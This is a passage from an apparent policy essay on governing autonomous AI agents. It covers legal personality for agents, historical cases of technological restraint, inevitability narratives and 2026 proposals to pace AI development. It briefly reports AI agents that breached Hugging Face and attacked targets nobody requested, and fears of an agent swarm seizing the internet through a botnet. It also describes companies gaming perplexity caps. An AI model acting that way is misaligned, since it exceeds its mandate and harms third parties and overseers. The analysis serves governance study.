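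If no owner can pay, the law could try to make the agent pay. Qu and colleagues discuss giving self-sovereign agents a limited legal personality, similar to a corporation's. People could then sue an agent, and courts could fine it or order it to stop. The law could also require it to carry insurance or post a bond, money set aside in advance for victims. The argument for legal personality is practical, since a court needs a stable target with assets. It does not imply that the agent has human-like rights.

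In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider giving the most sophisticated robots legal status as "electronic persons" responsible for the damage they cause. More than 150 experts objected in an open letter in 2018, partly because manufacturers could use the status to escape liability. The Commission did not adopt the idea.

Qu and colleagues also worry that a developer could put $10,000 in an agent's wallet, collect its profits and leave the agent as the only party liable for a $1 million claim. The victims would then recover 1% of their loss. Qu and colleagues propose letting courts freeze or seize the agent's funds while keeping people liable if they materially contributed to or benefited from its deployment, especially if they left out required safeguards.

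Keeping makers liable answers most of the objection, but legal personality then adds little when the maker is known and solvent. It adds most when the maker has vanished, which is also when it is hardest to enforce. Nobody can close the agent's cryptocurrency wallet directly, so a court would have to act through exchanges and hosting companies, and it could not collect a bond that an anonymous founder never posted. An agent that earns as little as OpenLife's would also have almost nothing to seize. Legal personality could make cooperative agents easier to sue, but it would barely affect a group that wants to avoid responsibility.

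### What stops projects in practice

To find out why organisations give up on AI systems, Chappidi and Singh (2026), in *To Build or Not to Build?*, examined 91 abandoned systems from a public database of AI incidents and surveyed 28 practitioners. The practitioners described 12 abandoned projects and five that they thought their organisations should have abandoned. An earlier study, by Redden, Brand and colleagues (2022), in *Automating Public Services*, found 61 cases in which governments had cancelled, paused or banned automated decision systems. Each case could have several causes:

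| Cause | 91 public incidents (Chappidi and Singh) | 17 survey cases (Chappidi and Singh) | 61 government systems (Redden and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor performance or development problems | Over 25% | 82% | 51% |
| Protest or other outside feedback | About half | 47% | 43% |
| Law or regulation | About 41% | 6% | 31% |
| Lack of money, staff or computing power | 4% | 53% | Not counted separately |

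The categories do not match exactly. For example, feedback in the survey can come from a company's own users or employees, while the government figure covers criticism and protest by civil society.

The large differences come mostly from where the researchers looked. Systems enter an incident database because they have caused public trouble, and 85% of the abandoned systems there had already been deployed. The survey also captured projects that organisations dropped quietly. Only one of its 17 cases involved a legal concern, but the sample is small, and company lawyers may reject ideas before a project begins. Such rejections are rarely recorded.

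If the survey is roughly right, companies mainly abandon AI because it doesn't work well enough or costs too much. Better and cheaper models remove those barriers. One practitioner warned a client about false output, but the client still wanted an AI solution.

Law and protest were more effective against governments. Of the 61 systems, 31 were already in use when officials stopped them, 18 of them after a government review or legal challenge. The Netherlands gave up SyRI, a system for detecting welfare fraud, after a court ruled in 2020 that it violated the right to private life. Michigan used an automated system to assess unemployment fraud for about two years before stopping. These cases show that institutions can stop using an automated system, but only after it has harmed people, so they offer little reassurance about a system that nobody can withdraw.

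The studies also cannot give a success rate. Redden and colleagues had no register of government systems, so nobody knows how many comparable systems stayed in use. Under 5% of entries in the incident database involved abandonment, although a keyword search may have missed some cases.

Chappidi and Singh also found that abandoned systems often return. Uber suspended its self-driving cars in Tempe, Arizona, but continued in Pittsburgh. HireVue, which sells software for screening job applicants, dropped its facial analysis and kept the rest of the product.

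### Has public opposition changed anything?

In a poll of 2,140 American adults in late September 2026, 64% thought AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). The share who thought it was too fast was 76% among Democrats and 54% among Republicans. About eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, according to Ortutay and Sanders.

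A majority was already worried seven months earlier. In February, 63% said AI was advancing too quickly, according to the Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026). The two questions offered different answer choices, so comparing them cannot show small changes in opinion.

Public opposition has stopped particular uses of AI. Redden and colleagues counted 18 pre-emptive bans or moratoria, many of them on facial recognition, and civil society criticism or protest contributed to 26 of the 61 cases they studied. People in those campaigns could name the system, the agency responsible and often the victims. It is much harder to organise against a setting that lets a company's AI agent place orders without approval.

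An accident and the regulator's response can help push one company out of an autonomous business without ending that business, as happened with robotaxis, which carry passengers without a human driver. California suspended Cruise's permits in October 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian, and Cruise's owner, General Motors, stopped funding the service in December 2024. Its competitor Waymo kept operating and expanded.

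There is little sign that general opposition has made companies withdraw autonomous agents. Voters also have no obvious way to turn their views into policy. Labow reports that 39% trust neither party to do a good job on AI, while only about a fifth prefer either one. Opposition to data centers, which became a prominent issue in the 2026 midterm campaigns, may have more practical effect because a town can refuse a building permit. Such refusals would mainly slow groups that need huge amounts of computing power, and would hardly affect someone running a small agent on rented chips.

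### How many groups can the law reach?

Qu and colleagues object that liability deters only law-abiding developers. They are right, but how much this matters depends on how many capable groups are anonymous or willing to break the law.

Almost all the groups that can train a leading model are well-known companies with offices, bank accounts and staff, so at least one government can enforce its laws against them. Thousands of groups could run a large open-weight model. Most are businesses, universities and public bodies, so a reasonable guess is that more than nine in ten obey the law, though nobody has counted. Even supposedly self-supporting agents were mostly launched publicly. Truth Terminal, Spore.fun, Automaton and OpenLife all had named people or companies behind them, although an anonymous project would be less likely to attract attention.

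A law that deters most groups can still fail if a single release is enough to cause the harm it is meant to prevent. If 1,000 groups could release a dangerous agent and each had an independent 1% chance of doing so, at least one release would be practically certain. A law that completely deterred 99% of them would leave ten groups and reduce the chance to about 10%. But the groups that ignore the law are probably the ones most willing to release an agent. If each of the remaining ten had a 20% chance of doing so, the chance of at least one release would be about 89%.

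The law is therefore a potentially strong barrier to systems that only leading developers can build, but a much weaker one once similar open-weight models become available, which currently takes months. It can still make fully autonomous agents rarer by holding hosting companies and payment services responsible for their customers, because even an anonymous founder needs somewhere to run the agent.

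Law constrains states less than it does other highly capable groups. States are easy to identify, but they write their own laws and can exempt their armed forces, as the EU did in the AI Act. Regulators are unlikely to stop their own government from building an autonomous system, and foreign courts seldom can.

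## Whether societies can leave a valuable technology unbuilt

Governments have sometimes left a valuable technology unused even though no court could have stopped them from using it. Such cases test the claim that strong incentives make a technology inevitable.

AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI might develop, runs the *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, which collects cases in which somebody could have gained a lot from a technology but held back because of ethical objections or risks to other people. The project excludes cases such as a company dropping a product because it would lose money. The researchers look for candidates by brainstorming, asking around and searching the literature, then pick a promising one and estimate how much value people gave up. Jeffrey Heninger completed three case studies in 2023, on geoengineering, nuclear power and human challenge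 trials.

### Geoengineering

Bostrom and colleagues illustrated the unilateralist's curse with a plan to cool the planet using sulphate particles, but no country has tried it. In AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), Heninger estimates that such geoengineering would directly cost $1 billion to $10 billion a year and that its benefit to the world would be $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century.

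Opponents stopped geoengineering at an early stage. Until 2006 scientists treated it as taboo and published only one or two papers on it a year. Paul Crutzen, a Nobel Prize-winning atmospheric chemist, then broke the taboo, and by 2009 scientists were publishing more than 50 a year. Outdoor experiments remained blocked, however, and researchers carried out neither of the two they attempted between 2010 and early 2023. Most climate scientists oppose geoengineering, so governments rarely fund such experiments, and environmental groups campaign against the few that researchers propose.

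Heninger thinks large countries are unwilling to deploy geoengineering because nobody has tested it outdoors. Korzekwa (2023), in *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project*, points out that this is circular, because opponents object that nobody has shown it to be safe, but their opposition prevents the research that could show it.

The restraint looks less impressive given how little any one country gave up. Heninger estimates a large country's net gain at about $10 billion a year, which is at most 1% of the global benefit. Korzekwa considers uncertainty about who could have captured the gains the main reason to doubt that the three cases show strong resistance to temptation. Sulphates would also work within months or years, so countries can wait until warming becomes more expensive, and some may only have postponed the decision.

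The taboo on geoengineering has continued to weaken. Carnegie Endowment's *Geoengineering* (2025) describes a growing tendency to present it as an emergency remedy. CleanTechnica's *Royal Society Report Geoengineering Is a Really Bad Idea* (2025), despite its headline, quotes a finding of "robust evidence" that globally coordinated deployment could lower temperatures.

In 2022 a small American start-up, Make Sunsets, acted alone by releasing balloons in Mexico that contained far too little sulphur dioxide to affect the climate. The Mexican government responded by announcing a ban. Cooling the planet would take years of flights, which other countries could see and try to stop.

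### Nuclear power

Countries with similar access to nuclear power have made opposite choices. France expanded nuclear power after the 1973 oil crisis, without a public or parliamentary debate, and it came to supply about 70% of the country's electricity. In Italy, 70% to 80% of voters took the anti-nuclear side in a 1987 referendum, a year after the Chernobyl disaster. Italy had closed all four of its plants by 1990. A later government planned new reactors, but 94% of voters rejected the plan in 2011, after the Fukushima accident in Japan.

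Germany also responded to Fukushima by deciding to close its nuclear plants, and shut down the last ones in April 2023. Heninger's *Resisted Technological Temptation* (AI Impacts, 2023) cites an estimate that closing about half of them added $1.6 billion in operating costs, $1.8 billion in climate damage and about 1,100 deaths from air pollution each year. The estimated benefits, from less nuclear waste and a lower risk of accidents, were $0.2 billion.

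The United States never banned nuclear power but made new plants extremely expensive. Its regulator kept adding safety rules, sometimes while a plant was under construction. Reactors begun in the late 1970s took 2.4 times as long to build as those begun in the 1960s and cost nine times as much. Companies then started almost no new reactors for decades. Heninger estimates that, under different regulation, generating a fifth of American electricity from nuclear power instead of coal would save $16 billion and prevent about 20,000 deaths a year. It is unclear whether anti-nuclear activists intended the high costs or the regulator had no reason to care about cost.

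Limiting the deployment of nuclear power also slowed its development. Builders normally learn to build a technology more cheaply as they build more of it. Korzekwa notes that this held for nuclear power until about 1970, when opposition and regulation reduced the number of plants and the opportunities to test new designs.

These different outcomes are strong evidence that political choices can override economic incentives, but much weaker evidence that all countries can show restraint. Italy's decision did not stop France from building reactors, and Italy has since imported French electricity.

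The restraint has not always lasted, either. Japan shut down all its reactors after Fukushima but later restarted some, and Belgium repealed its phase-out law in 2025. In the United States, demand from AI is helping to bring nuclear power back. Carnegie Endowment's *The Social Costs of an AI-Led Nuclear Energy Renaissance* (2025) names technology firms among the revival's major backers, and Jamison's *America's AI Future Rests on Nuclear Power* (2026) attributes their interest to the electricity needs of data centers. The AI Now Institute's *Reject AI as Justification to Roll Back Nuclear Energy Regulations* objects that the government is speeding up nuclear development at the expense of safety and oversight.

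### Human challenge trials

In a standard vaccine trial, researchers vaccinate thousands of people and wait to see how many catch the disease. In a human challenge trial, they deliberately expose volunteers to it, so they need fewer people and can finish sooner. Prindle Institute's *Medical Challenge Trials* recounts that researchers ran at least 60 challenge trials between 1970 and 2018, but British regulators did not approve one for COVID-19 until February 2021. Several vaccines were already in use by then.

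In the third study, AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), Heninger estimates that earlier challenge trials could have produced vaccines a few months sooner. That could have saved trillions of dollars and hundreds of thousands or even millions of lives.

Drug companies held back because of regulators and ethics boards. The United States created its system of review boards in 1974, after scandals such as the Tuskegee study, in which researchers left Black men with syphilis untreated. Korzekwa argues that regulators have lopsided incentives. People blame them for approving something that goes wrong, but give them little credit for approving something that goes well and rarely hold them responsible for the losses a refusal causes.

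The public does not seem to have demanded this caution. *Study Results Show Public Support for Alternative Vaccine Design* describes an international survey in which most people preferred the challenge design and 75% considered it ethical. More than 38,000 people had volunteered for challenge trials by early 2021.

However, the size of the sacrifice is uncertain. In *Vaccine Challenge Trials Present Ethical Issues to IRBs, HRPPs*, the bioethicist London doubts that challenge trials would have saved any time, because researchers would still have needed safety data on older people and others at high risk. If London is right, the boards gave up much less than Heninger estimates, and the case is little evidence of whether societies can forgo a very valuable technology.

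### When somebody breaks the rule

The Soviet Union joined the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, which bans the development of such weapons, and then secretly expanded its own programme. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Russia did not admit the military's responsibility until 1992. The convention did not require routine inspections, and a laboratory can use much of the same equipment to make vaccines or weapons. Other countries could therefore suspect a violation for years without being able to prove it.

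A much smaller group broke the norm against editing the genes of future children. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited. He had kept the births secret until then, so the norm failed to prevent them. But other scientists condemned the experiment and did not rush to copy it, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. One violation did not end the restraint, partly because each further case would have required another team, another clinic and other willing parents. An AI agent that could copy itself would not need new people for each copy.

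### What made restraint easier

The cases suggest several conditions that help people leave a technology unused. Autonomous AI meets few of them, and the answer depends on whether only leading developers can build the system or anyone can run it on an open-weight model:

| Condition | Where it helped | Systems only leading developers can build | Agents on open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible harm | Chernobyl and Fukushima turned voters against nuclear power | Weak so far | Weak so far |
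| Few capable actors | Only large states or alliances are likely to cool the planet | Strong | Weak |
| Costly inputs | Reactors need billions of dollars and years of construction | Strong for training, weaker for use | Weak |
| Easy detection | Nobody can build a reactor unnoticed for long | Partial | Weak |
| Early norms | A taboo kept geoengineering research tiny until 2006 | Weak | Weak |
| Gains that are hard to capture | Most benefits of geoengineering would go to other countries | Weak | Weak |

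Harm from autonomous agents is often spread across many customers and hard to trace, so it seldom takes the form of a single event like Fukushima. That could change quickly, and one dramatic accident with an agent might do more to change policy than a larger number of ordinary losses. Radiation from Fukushima killed very few people, yet Germany still abandoned a major source of electricity. Korzekwa warns that the response may also miss the actual problem. Chernobyl was a strong argument for building better reactors, but much of the public concluded that there should be none.

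Outside observers can only partly detect what even the leading developers are doing. They can find a large data center, but they cannot easily tell whether it is training a new AI model or updating a search engine. It is even harder for them to see whether a person still approves an agent's actions.

The norm against geoengineering worked because a small scientific community enforced it before many people had built careers on the subject. It is too late to do the same for AI agents, because companies already sell them and many thousands of researchers and engineers work on them. A norm against a narrower practice, such as running an agent that nobody can shut down, would still come early, because hardly anyone earns a living from that practice.

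Falling costs also make restraint harder for AI than for geoengineering. Heninger notes that economic growth could make geoengineering affordable for more groups, but the price of aircraft is not falling as quickly as the price of computing. AI developers can also keep much more of the value they create than a country that cools the whole planet can, so they face a stronger temptation than the actors in these cases did.

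Finally, past efforts to restrain a technology could succeed without stopping it completely. Someone worried about nuclear waste would probably consider two power plants about twice as bad as one, so halving the number of plants would remove half the problem. But if a single autonomous system could cause a global disaster, halving the number of systems might barely reduce the danger. Korzekwa concludes that even norms and rules as effective as those on nuclear power could then be inadequate.

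### Missing cases and temporary restraint

AI Impacts looked for examples of restraint, so its collection shows that restraint happens but not how often. Three successes out of four temptations would indicate a much higher rate of restraint than three out of four hundred. Its *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists further candidates that AI Impacts has not investigated, from airships to the use of nuclear explosions in construction. Some of them may have failed for ordinary commercial reasons.

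In *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), Matthijs Maas argues that people remember the dangerous weapons that states built and forget the ones they abandoned. Few people have heard of Edward Teller's plan for a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, or of the radiological "death dust" weapons that the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all gave up. When people do learn of an abandoned project, they tend to assume it could never have worked.

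The history of nuclear weapons comes closest to showing how often states give up a valuable technology. Maas counts between 31 and 38 programmes that states considered or began, and reports that they abandoned most of them, remarkably, given how valuable the weapons seemed. Yet nine states now have nuclear weapons. This history gives reason to expect that most groups will hold back from building fully autonomous AI, but also to doubt that all of them will. The argument that one willing group is enough requires only that some group doesn't hold back.

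Whether a technology stays abandoned depends partly on why it was abandoned. In Maas's examples, the reasons range from concern about risk and treaty commitments to high costs and disputes between government departments. A state that cancels a weapon because it costs too much may revive it when the price falls. Maas also lists features that made unilateral restraint easier, including a long development path with no profitable products along the way and a single institution in control of the work. AI has neither, since developers can sell each improvement and many of them compete.

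A society that has gone without a technology for decades may still return to it. Italy has had no nuclear power for more than 35 years, but that doesn't prove it has given it up forever. For most practical purposes, though, a delay that long in building fully autonomous AI would matter a great deal, because it would give researchers time to make the systems safer and governments time to prepare for them.

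A delay also provides less protection when a group can reverse its decision quickly. If Italy changed its policy, it would still need years to build a reactor, and its neighbours would see the construction. A company that already has a capable agent but requires human approval could remove that requirement in an afternoon. A decision not to build a capability is therefore more durable than a decision only to restrict its use.

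### Does believing in inevitability help to cause it?

Nuclear power counts against technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic regardless of what people and institutions choose. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, distinguishes this strong form from a weaker one, in which society has some influence but technical momentum matters more. Jedlička prefers the military historian Roland's metaphor, in which an invention opens a door and people decide whether to go through it. Determinism is still useful because attention to physical and technical limits can rule out some futures.

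A prediction can also change what it predicts. Jedlička gives the example of a sound bank that fails because its customers all expect it to and withdraw their money. Several writers think that talk of AI as inevitable similarly helps bring it about.

Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, trace the idea that advanced AI is inevitable to Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and novelist. In 1993 Vinge argued that superhuman AI would offer such an advantage that people would stop at nothing to build it first. Fisher and Severini reply that this belief itself creates much of the pressure to build it. If artificial general intelligence does become inevitable, they argue, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors came to believe it was.

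They also place a heavy burden of proof on anyone who claims certainty, who must show that non-biological intelligence is possible and recognisable, that past patterns will continue, and that technology will keep improving exponentially. Long-term forecasts have a poor record, whether they predict rapid growth or a plateau. In 1909 the historian Henry Adams extrapolated the growth of coal extraction and predicted that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025. Theodore Modis, a critic of such forecasts, predicted in 2005 that internet use would level off at about 72%, but in the United States it has passed 90%.

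Since Fisher and Severini wrote, AI has advanced so far that doubts about whether it can do difficult intellectual work are much weaker. Their point about competition still applies, because it concerns what people do with a technology they expect to work. But they assert the effect of competition without measuring it.

#### When expectations matter

Whether expectations can cause a race depends on what each competitor wants. Suppose two companies each gain 3 if both keep their agents supervised and 1 if both stop supervising them. If only one stops, it gains 2 and the other gets nothing. Each company does best by copying the other, so it should stop supervising only if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to do so. A widespread belief that everyone will stop could make both companies stop, even though both would be better off if neither did.

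Now suppose that a company gains 4 by being the only one to stop. It should stop whatever it expects the other to do, because 4 is more than 3 and 1 is more than nothing. Changing the story would not affect this choice, which depends only on the gains. A law that fined the company, for example, could change those.

#### In the Senate and in company essays

*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) studied six US Senate hearings on AI from 2023 and 2024 and found that industry witnesses often presented AI development as unstoppable. Nvidia's chief scientist, William Dally, told senators that "the AI genie is already out of the bottle", and Senator Cory Booker had used the same image in an earlier hearing. Senator Richard Blumenthal said of a proposed pause, "I don't think it's going to happen".

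Leach points out that industry representatives contradicted themselves by describing AI as inevitable while warning that strict regulation could stifle it. If regulation can stifle AI, political choices can change its course. The industry could answer that a law might slow American companies without slowing the rest of the world, but that claim about other countries' behaviour needs its own evidence.

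Leach also argues that the belief in inevitability leads legislators to dismiss measures that would slow AI. Both the belief and the dismissal appear in the hearings, but this does not establish that one caused the other. Blumenthal is a partial counterexample, because he expected no pause but still wanted to control the technology. In September 2023 he and Senator Josh Hawley proposed requiring developers of the most advanced models to have a licence, though Congress did not pass the proposal.

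The heads of AI companies have told similar stories in writing. Barkett (2026), in *The Compulsory Imaginary*, compares two essays from autumn 2024, one by Sam Altman of OpenAI and one by Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Altman presents AI as the next step after the Stone Age, the Agricultural Age and the Industrial Age, and sums up decades of research as "deep learning worked". Barkett objects that this phrase hides the choices of the companies and investors who made it work. Barkett attributes the story partly to the position Altman and Amodei share, because they tell much the same one despite being competitors with different styles.

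The evidence that Amodei is a determinist is weaker. The passage Barkett quotes about where humanity "was already headed" concerns democracy and the rule of law, and Amodei qualifies it with "if not inevitably". Barkett also acknowledges that two essays cannot show whether readers believed them.

Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), in *The Stories We Govern By*, find belief in a fixed future outside companies too, among people who fear human extinction, people who want AI to advance as fast as possible, and some critics who consider AI's present harms too entrenched to reform. They also cite research that found the same assumption in the national AI strategies of China, the United States, France and Germany.

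But their own examples include the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which expects disaster if development continues. It calls for an international halt, so it does not believe that disaster is inevitable.

#### Naming an incentive is not determinism

Chan and colleagues, who listed the incentives behind more agentic systems, anticipated the objection that they were encouraging fatalism. They accept that a belief in inevitability can excuse developers from responsibility and discourage regulation. But they argue that researchers can campaign to ban a system while studying how to reduce its harm in case the campaign fails. They admit that studying harm reduction can make the system seem inevitable, and recommend careful wording to avoid that.

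Their reply is sound but limited. Doctors who describe why people smoke do not imply that everyone will. An incentive makes an action more likely, and a list of incentives can help governments decide what to change. But it is a mistake to conclude that somebody will certainly do something because many groups have a reason to, without considering what might stop them.

People who argue that fully autonomous AI is inevitable would have to say which system they mean and by what date they expect it, so that their prediction could be proved wrong. They would also have to show that the incentives to build it will outlast a serious accident, a change in the law and a fall in profits. The best historical evidence would be a fair sample of technologies that many groups could afford and easily hide, chosen without regard to whether anyone built them. If nearly every one had been built, the argument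 would be much stronger.

Critics would have to show that companies' expectations about rivals change their decisions. They could look for companies that relaxed their precautions only because they expected a rival to do so. OpenAI's clause allowing it to adjust its safeguards after a rival's release is weak evidence, because it covers what the company may do rather than what it has done. Internal records from before and after a company learned that a rival had held back would be a better test. Greater caution afterward would show that expectations mattered, while moving even faster would suggest that the company was responding to the advantage of being the only one going ahead.

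## Agreements to slow or limit AI development

A country's laws cannot bind laboratories abroad and seldom restrain its own army, so stopping every group willing to build fully autonomous AI would take an agreement among companies and states. By mid-September 2026, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI had all said that AI development should slow down, but they had not agreed on a limit or on who would enforce it.

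### What holds an agreement together

An agreement can stop every willing group from building fully autonomous AI only if it covers every group able to build it, detects those that do, and ensures that building it would leave a group worse off. If just two groups remained outside the agreement, each with an independent 20% chance of going ahead, there would be a 36% chance that at least one did.

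Groups inside the agreement also need a reason to keep it. Suppose two developers, A and B, can each hold back or race. A's payoff comes first in each cell:

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 6, 6 | 0, 8 |
| A races | 8, 0 | 2, 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 8 by racing and 6 by holding back. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and nothing by holding back. A therefore races whatever B does, and so does B, which leaves both with 2 when they could have had 6, a prisoner's dilemma. In *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, Martin thinks that Anthropic and OpenAI see their situation this way, since neither wants to slow down without assurance that the other won't take advantage.

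Enforcement changes the payoffs. Let F be the penalty for racing and d the chance that an inspector detects it. Racing gains a developer 2 whatever the other one does, so holding back is the better choice if:

d × F > 2

With a penalty of 5, restraint is stable only when the chance of detection is above 40%. A penalty of 1 would not be enough even if inspectors caught every breach.

No court can reliably penalise a state for breaking an agreement to slow or limit AI development. The only punishment may be that the other side starts racing too, so it matters how quickly cheating is detected. Suppose each side gets a payoff of 6 a month while both comply, and a side that cheats gets 8 a month until the other notices, then 2 a month. If each side values next month's payoff at 90% of this month's, cheating is the better choice when it stays hidden for at least eleven months. If both value it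 at only 70%, four months is enough. Automated AI research may push developers towards the lower figure, because a short head start could decide the race.

Fear of an accident can also make restraint stable. If A thinks racing has a 30% chance of a disaster that leaves it with nothing, the expected value of racing alone falls from 8 to 5.6, less than the 6 it gets if both hold back. But this works only while B holds back, because if B races, A expects 1.4 from racing too and nothing from holding back. Developers therefore need a way to check on one another even if they all fear the same disaster.

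### What the 2026 proposals would limit

The idea of a joint pause predates the alarm of 2026. *Coordinated pausing*, by Alaga and Schuett, proposed that when one developer's model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, other developers should pause related work too. That would remove much of the disadvantage of discovering a danger first.

On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives and chief scientists, published the open letter "Pacing the Frontier", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development. The commentary *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* notes that they wanted to prepare for future coordination and did not call for an immediate slowdown. They said every company and country faced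 intense pressure not to slow down alone.

The US government had already shown that it could hold back individual American companies, but there were no tools for slowing all developers at once. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6.

In September, Anthropic's chief executive called for an actual slowdown. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons: AI was increasingly helping to build its successors, and the OpenAI agents that breached Hugging Face had attacked targets nobody asked them to attack. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet. The essay proposes three steps:

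- each leading company gives outside evaluators continuing access like an employee's, so that they can check its promises and report incidents;
- companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes such coordination difficult;
- democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

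Amodei does not want companies to stop training models. He argues that a pause made little sense in 2023 because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about controlling powerful agents. With current models, an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger if researchers used it well.

On 29 September, President Trump and six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The accord is voluntary and creates no legally binding rules (Kanchwala, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as pressing ahead and self-policing.

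Amodei (2026) turned to legislation in November. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* proposes compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies, and government power to block risky training. It would also slow self-improvement by making a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei still considers a general pause "both infeasible and undesirable".

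In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, company leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve, and a developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman want the first limit to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. They did not say where to set that limit, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

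| Proposal | What it would limit | Who would check | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees' letter, July | Nothing yet | Not specified | Not specified |
| Amodei, September | Progress that outruns safety work | Evaluators inside each company | Left to governments |
| White House accord, September | No common limit on capability | Auditors and company boards | None in law |
| Amodei, November | How soon a much stronger model helps build the next | Evaluators and outside testers | Government can block training |
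| Altman and Brockman, November | Capability relative to people | Not specified | Not specified |

Only Amodei's November proposal comes close to meeting all three conditions for stability, and only within one country. The proposals also deal mainly with how capable models become, so a company could comply with a capability limit and still let its existing agents work unsupervised for months.

### Perplexity as the yardstick

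A limit on capability needs a measure that rival companies can share. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed perplexity, as Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reported. Perplexity measures how unsure a model is about the next piece of text, so a perplexity of 10 means that it is as unsure, on average, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options. It is another way of expressing pretraining loss:

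perplexity = e^loss

Lower perplexity means better prediction, so a limit would bar developers from going below a certain value. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, observes that loss has remained a useful measure of progress while many benchmarks have become obsolete. However, Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes Pachocki's admission that sharing the figures gives competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position.

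Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's own figures. He considers loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in using it as a limit. According to Lorica's summary, Anthropic expects that a cap would give companies an incentive to get more out of reinforcement learning, which the measure leaves out, and that they could use the waiting time to find better ways to train models. Lorica reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and the later o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, with much of the gain coming from reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning has alignment problems of its own, so a cap on perplexity could shift effort to a riskier method.

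Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, warn that companies could game perplexity scores. For example, a developer could build a very capable model that never writes the letter Z. It would assign zero probability to any text containing a Z, so its perplexity on that text would be infinite. An auditor would spot this trick at once, but a company could find subtler ones. Some honest changes to training would also make scores hard to compare.

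They also expect companies to keep discovering better algorithms while a cap prevents their full use. Suppose a cap lasts twelve months and a company then needs only three months to apply the improvements it has saved up. The cap would still have delayed the more capable model, but society would have to adapt to a year's progress in three months. During the cap, somebody could also leak or steal the unused methods. Larsen and colleagues think that current pretrained models may already be good enough for further training to turn them into superhuman AI researchers, which could then find ways around the cap.

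They nevertheless support the proposal, provided that a reasonable third party judges compliance, because a flawed standard would still gain time and governments or companies could improve it. The amount of time gained is very uncertain. At the pace Cotra and Denain measured for OpenAI after February 2026, a developer would reach a limit set 0.05 below the current loss in about four months. At the pace of the preceding years, reaching it would have taken more than two years. A limit fixed in advance could therefore be far too strict or far too loose by the time it mattered.

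### How well commitments have held

Anthropic's 2023 safety policy committed it to pausing if its precautions fell behind its models' capabilities. In February 2026 the company dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. Kaplan told *TIME* that such commitments made little sense if competitors were racing ahead. His reasoning matches the payoff table, in which a developer that holds back alone gets the worst result. The decision shows that a company under competitive pressure can revise a promise that only it enforces.

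Some commitments burden companies less and may last longer. Amodei reported in November that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, as promised in September. The evaluators may learn trade secrets, but they don't have to slow the company down, and having them in place makes a later agreement easier to verify.

Companies have also accepted delays without an agreement. In August, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported a pause in training. According to Constantin, OpenAI says that a September pause in training and testing had "a real competitive cost". These pauses are evidence that a company will sometimes slow down alone, but they followed accidents inside OpenAI, and OpenAI decided when it was safe to continue.

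Joint promises have so far been weak. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. The signers promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, so even a strict version would not have covered several of the groups most able to build advanced systems.

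Two weeks later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop, within a year, a global framework for managing AI risks with independent oversight, Al Jazeera reported. The UN could bring in countries that the Paris Call left out, but Guterres's appeal is not binding. Countries have discussed autonomous weapons at the UN for years without agreeing even on a definition.

### China's position

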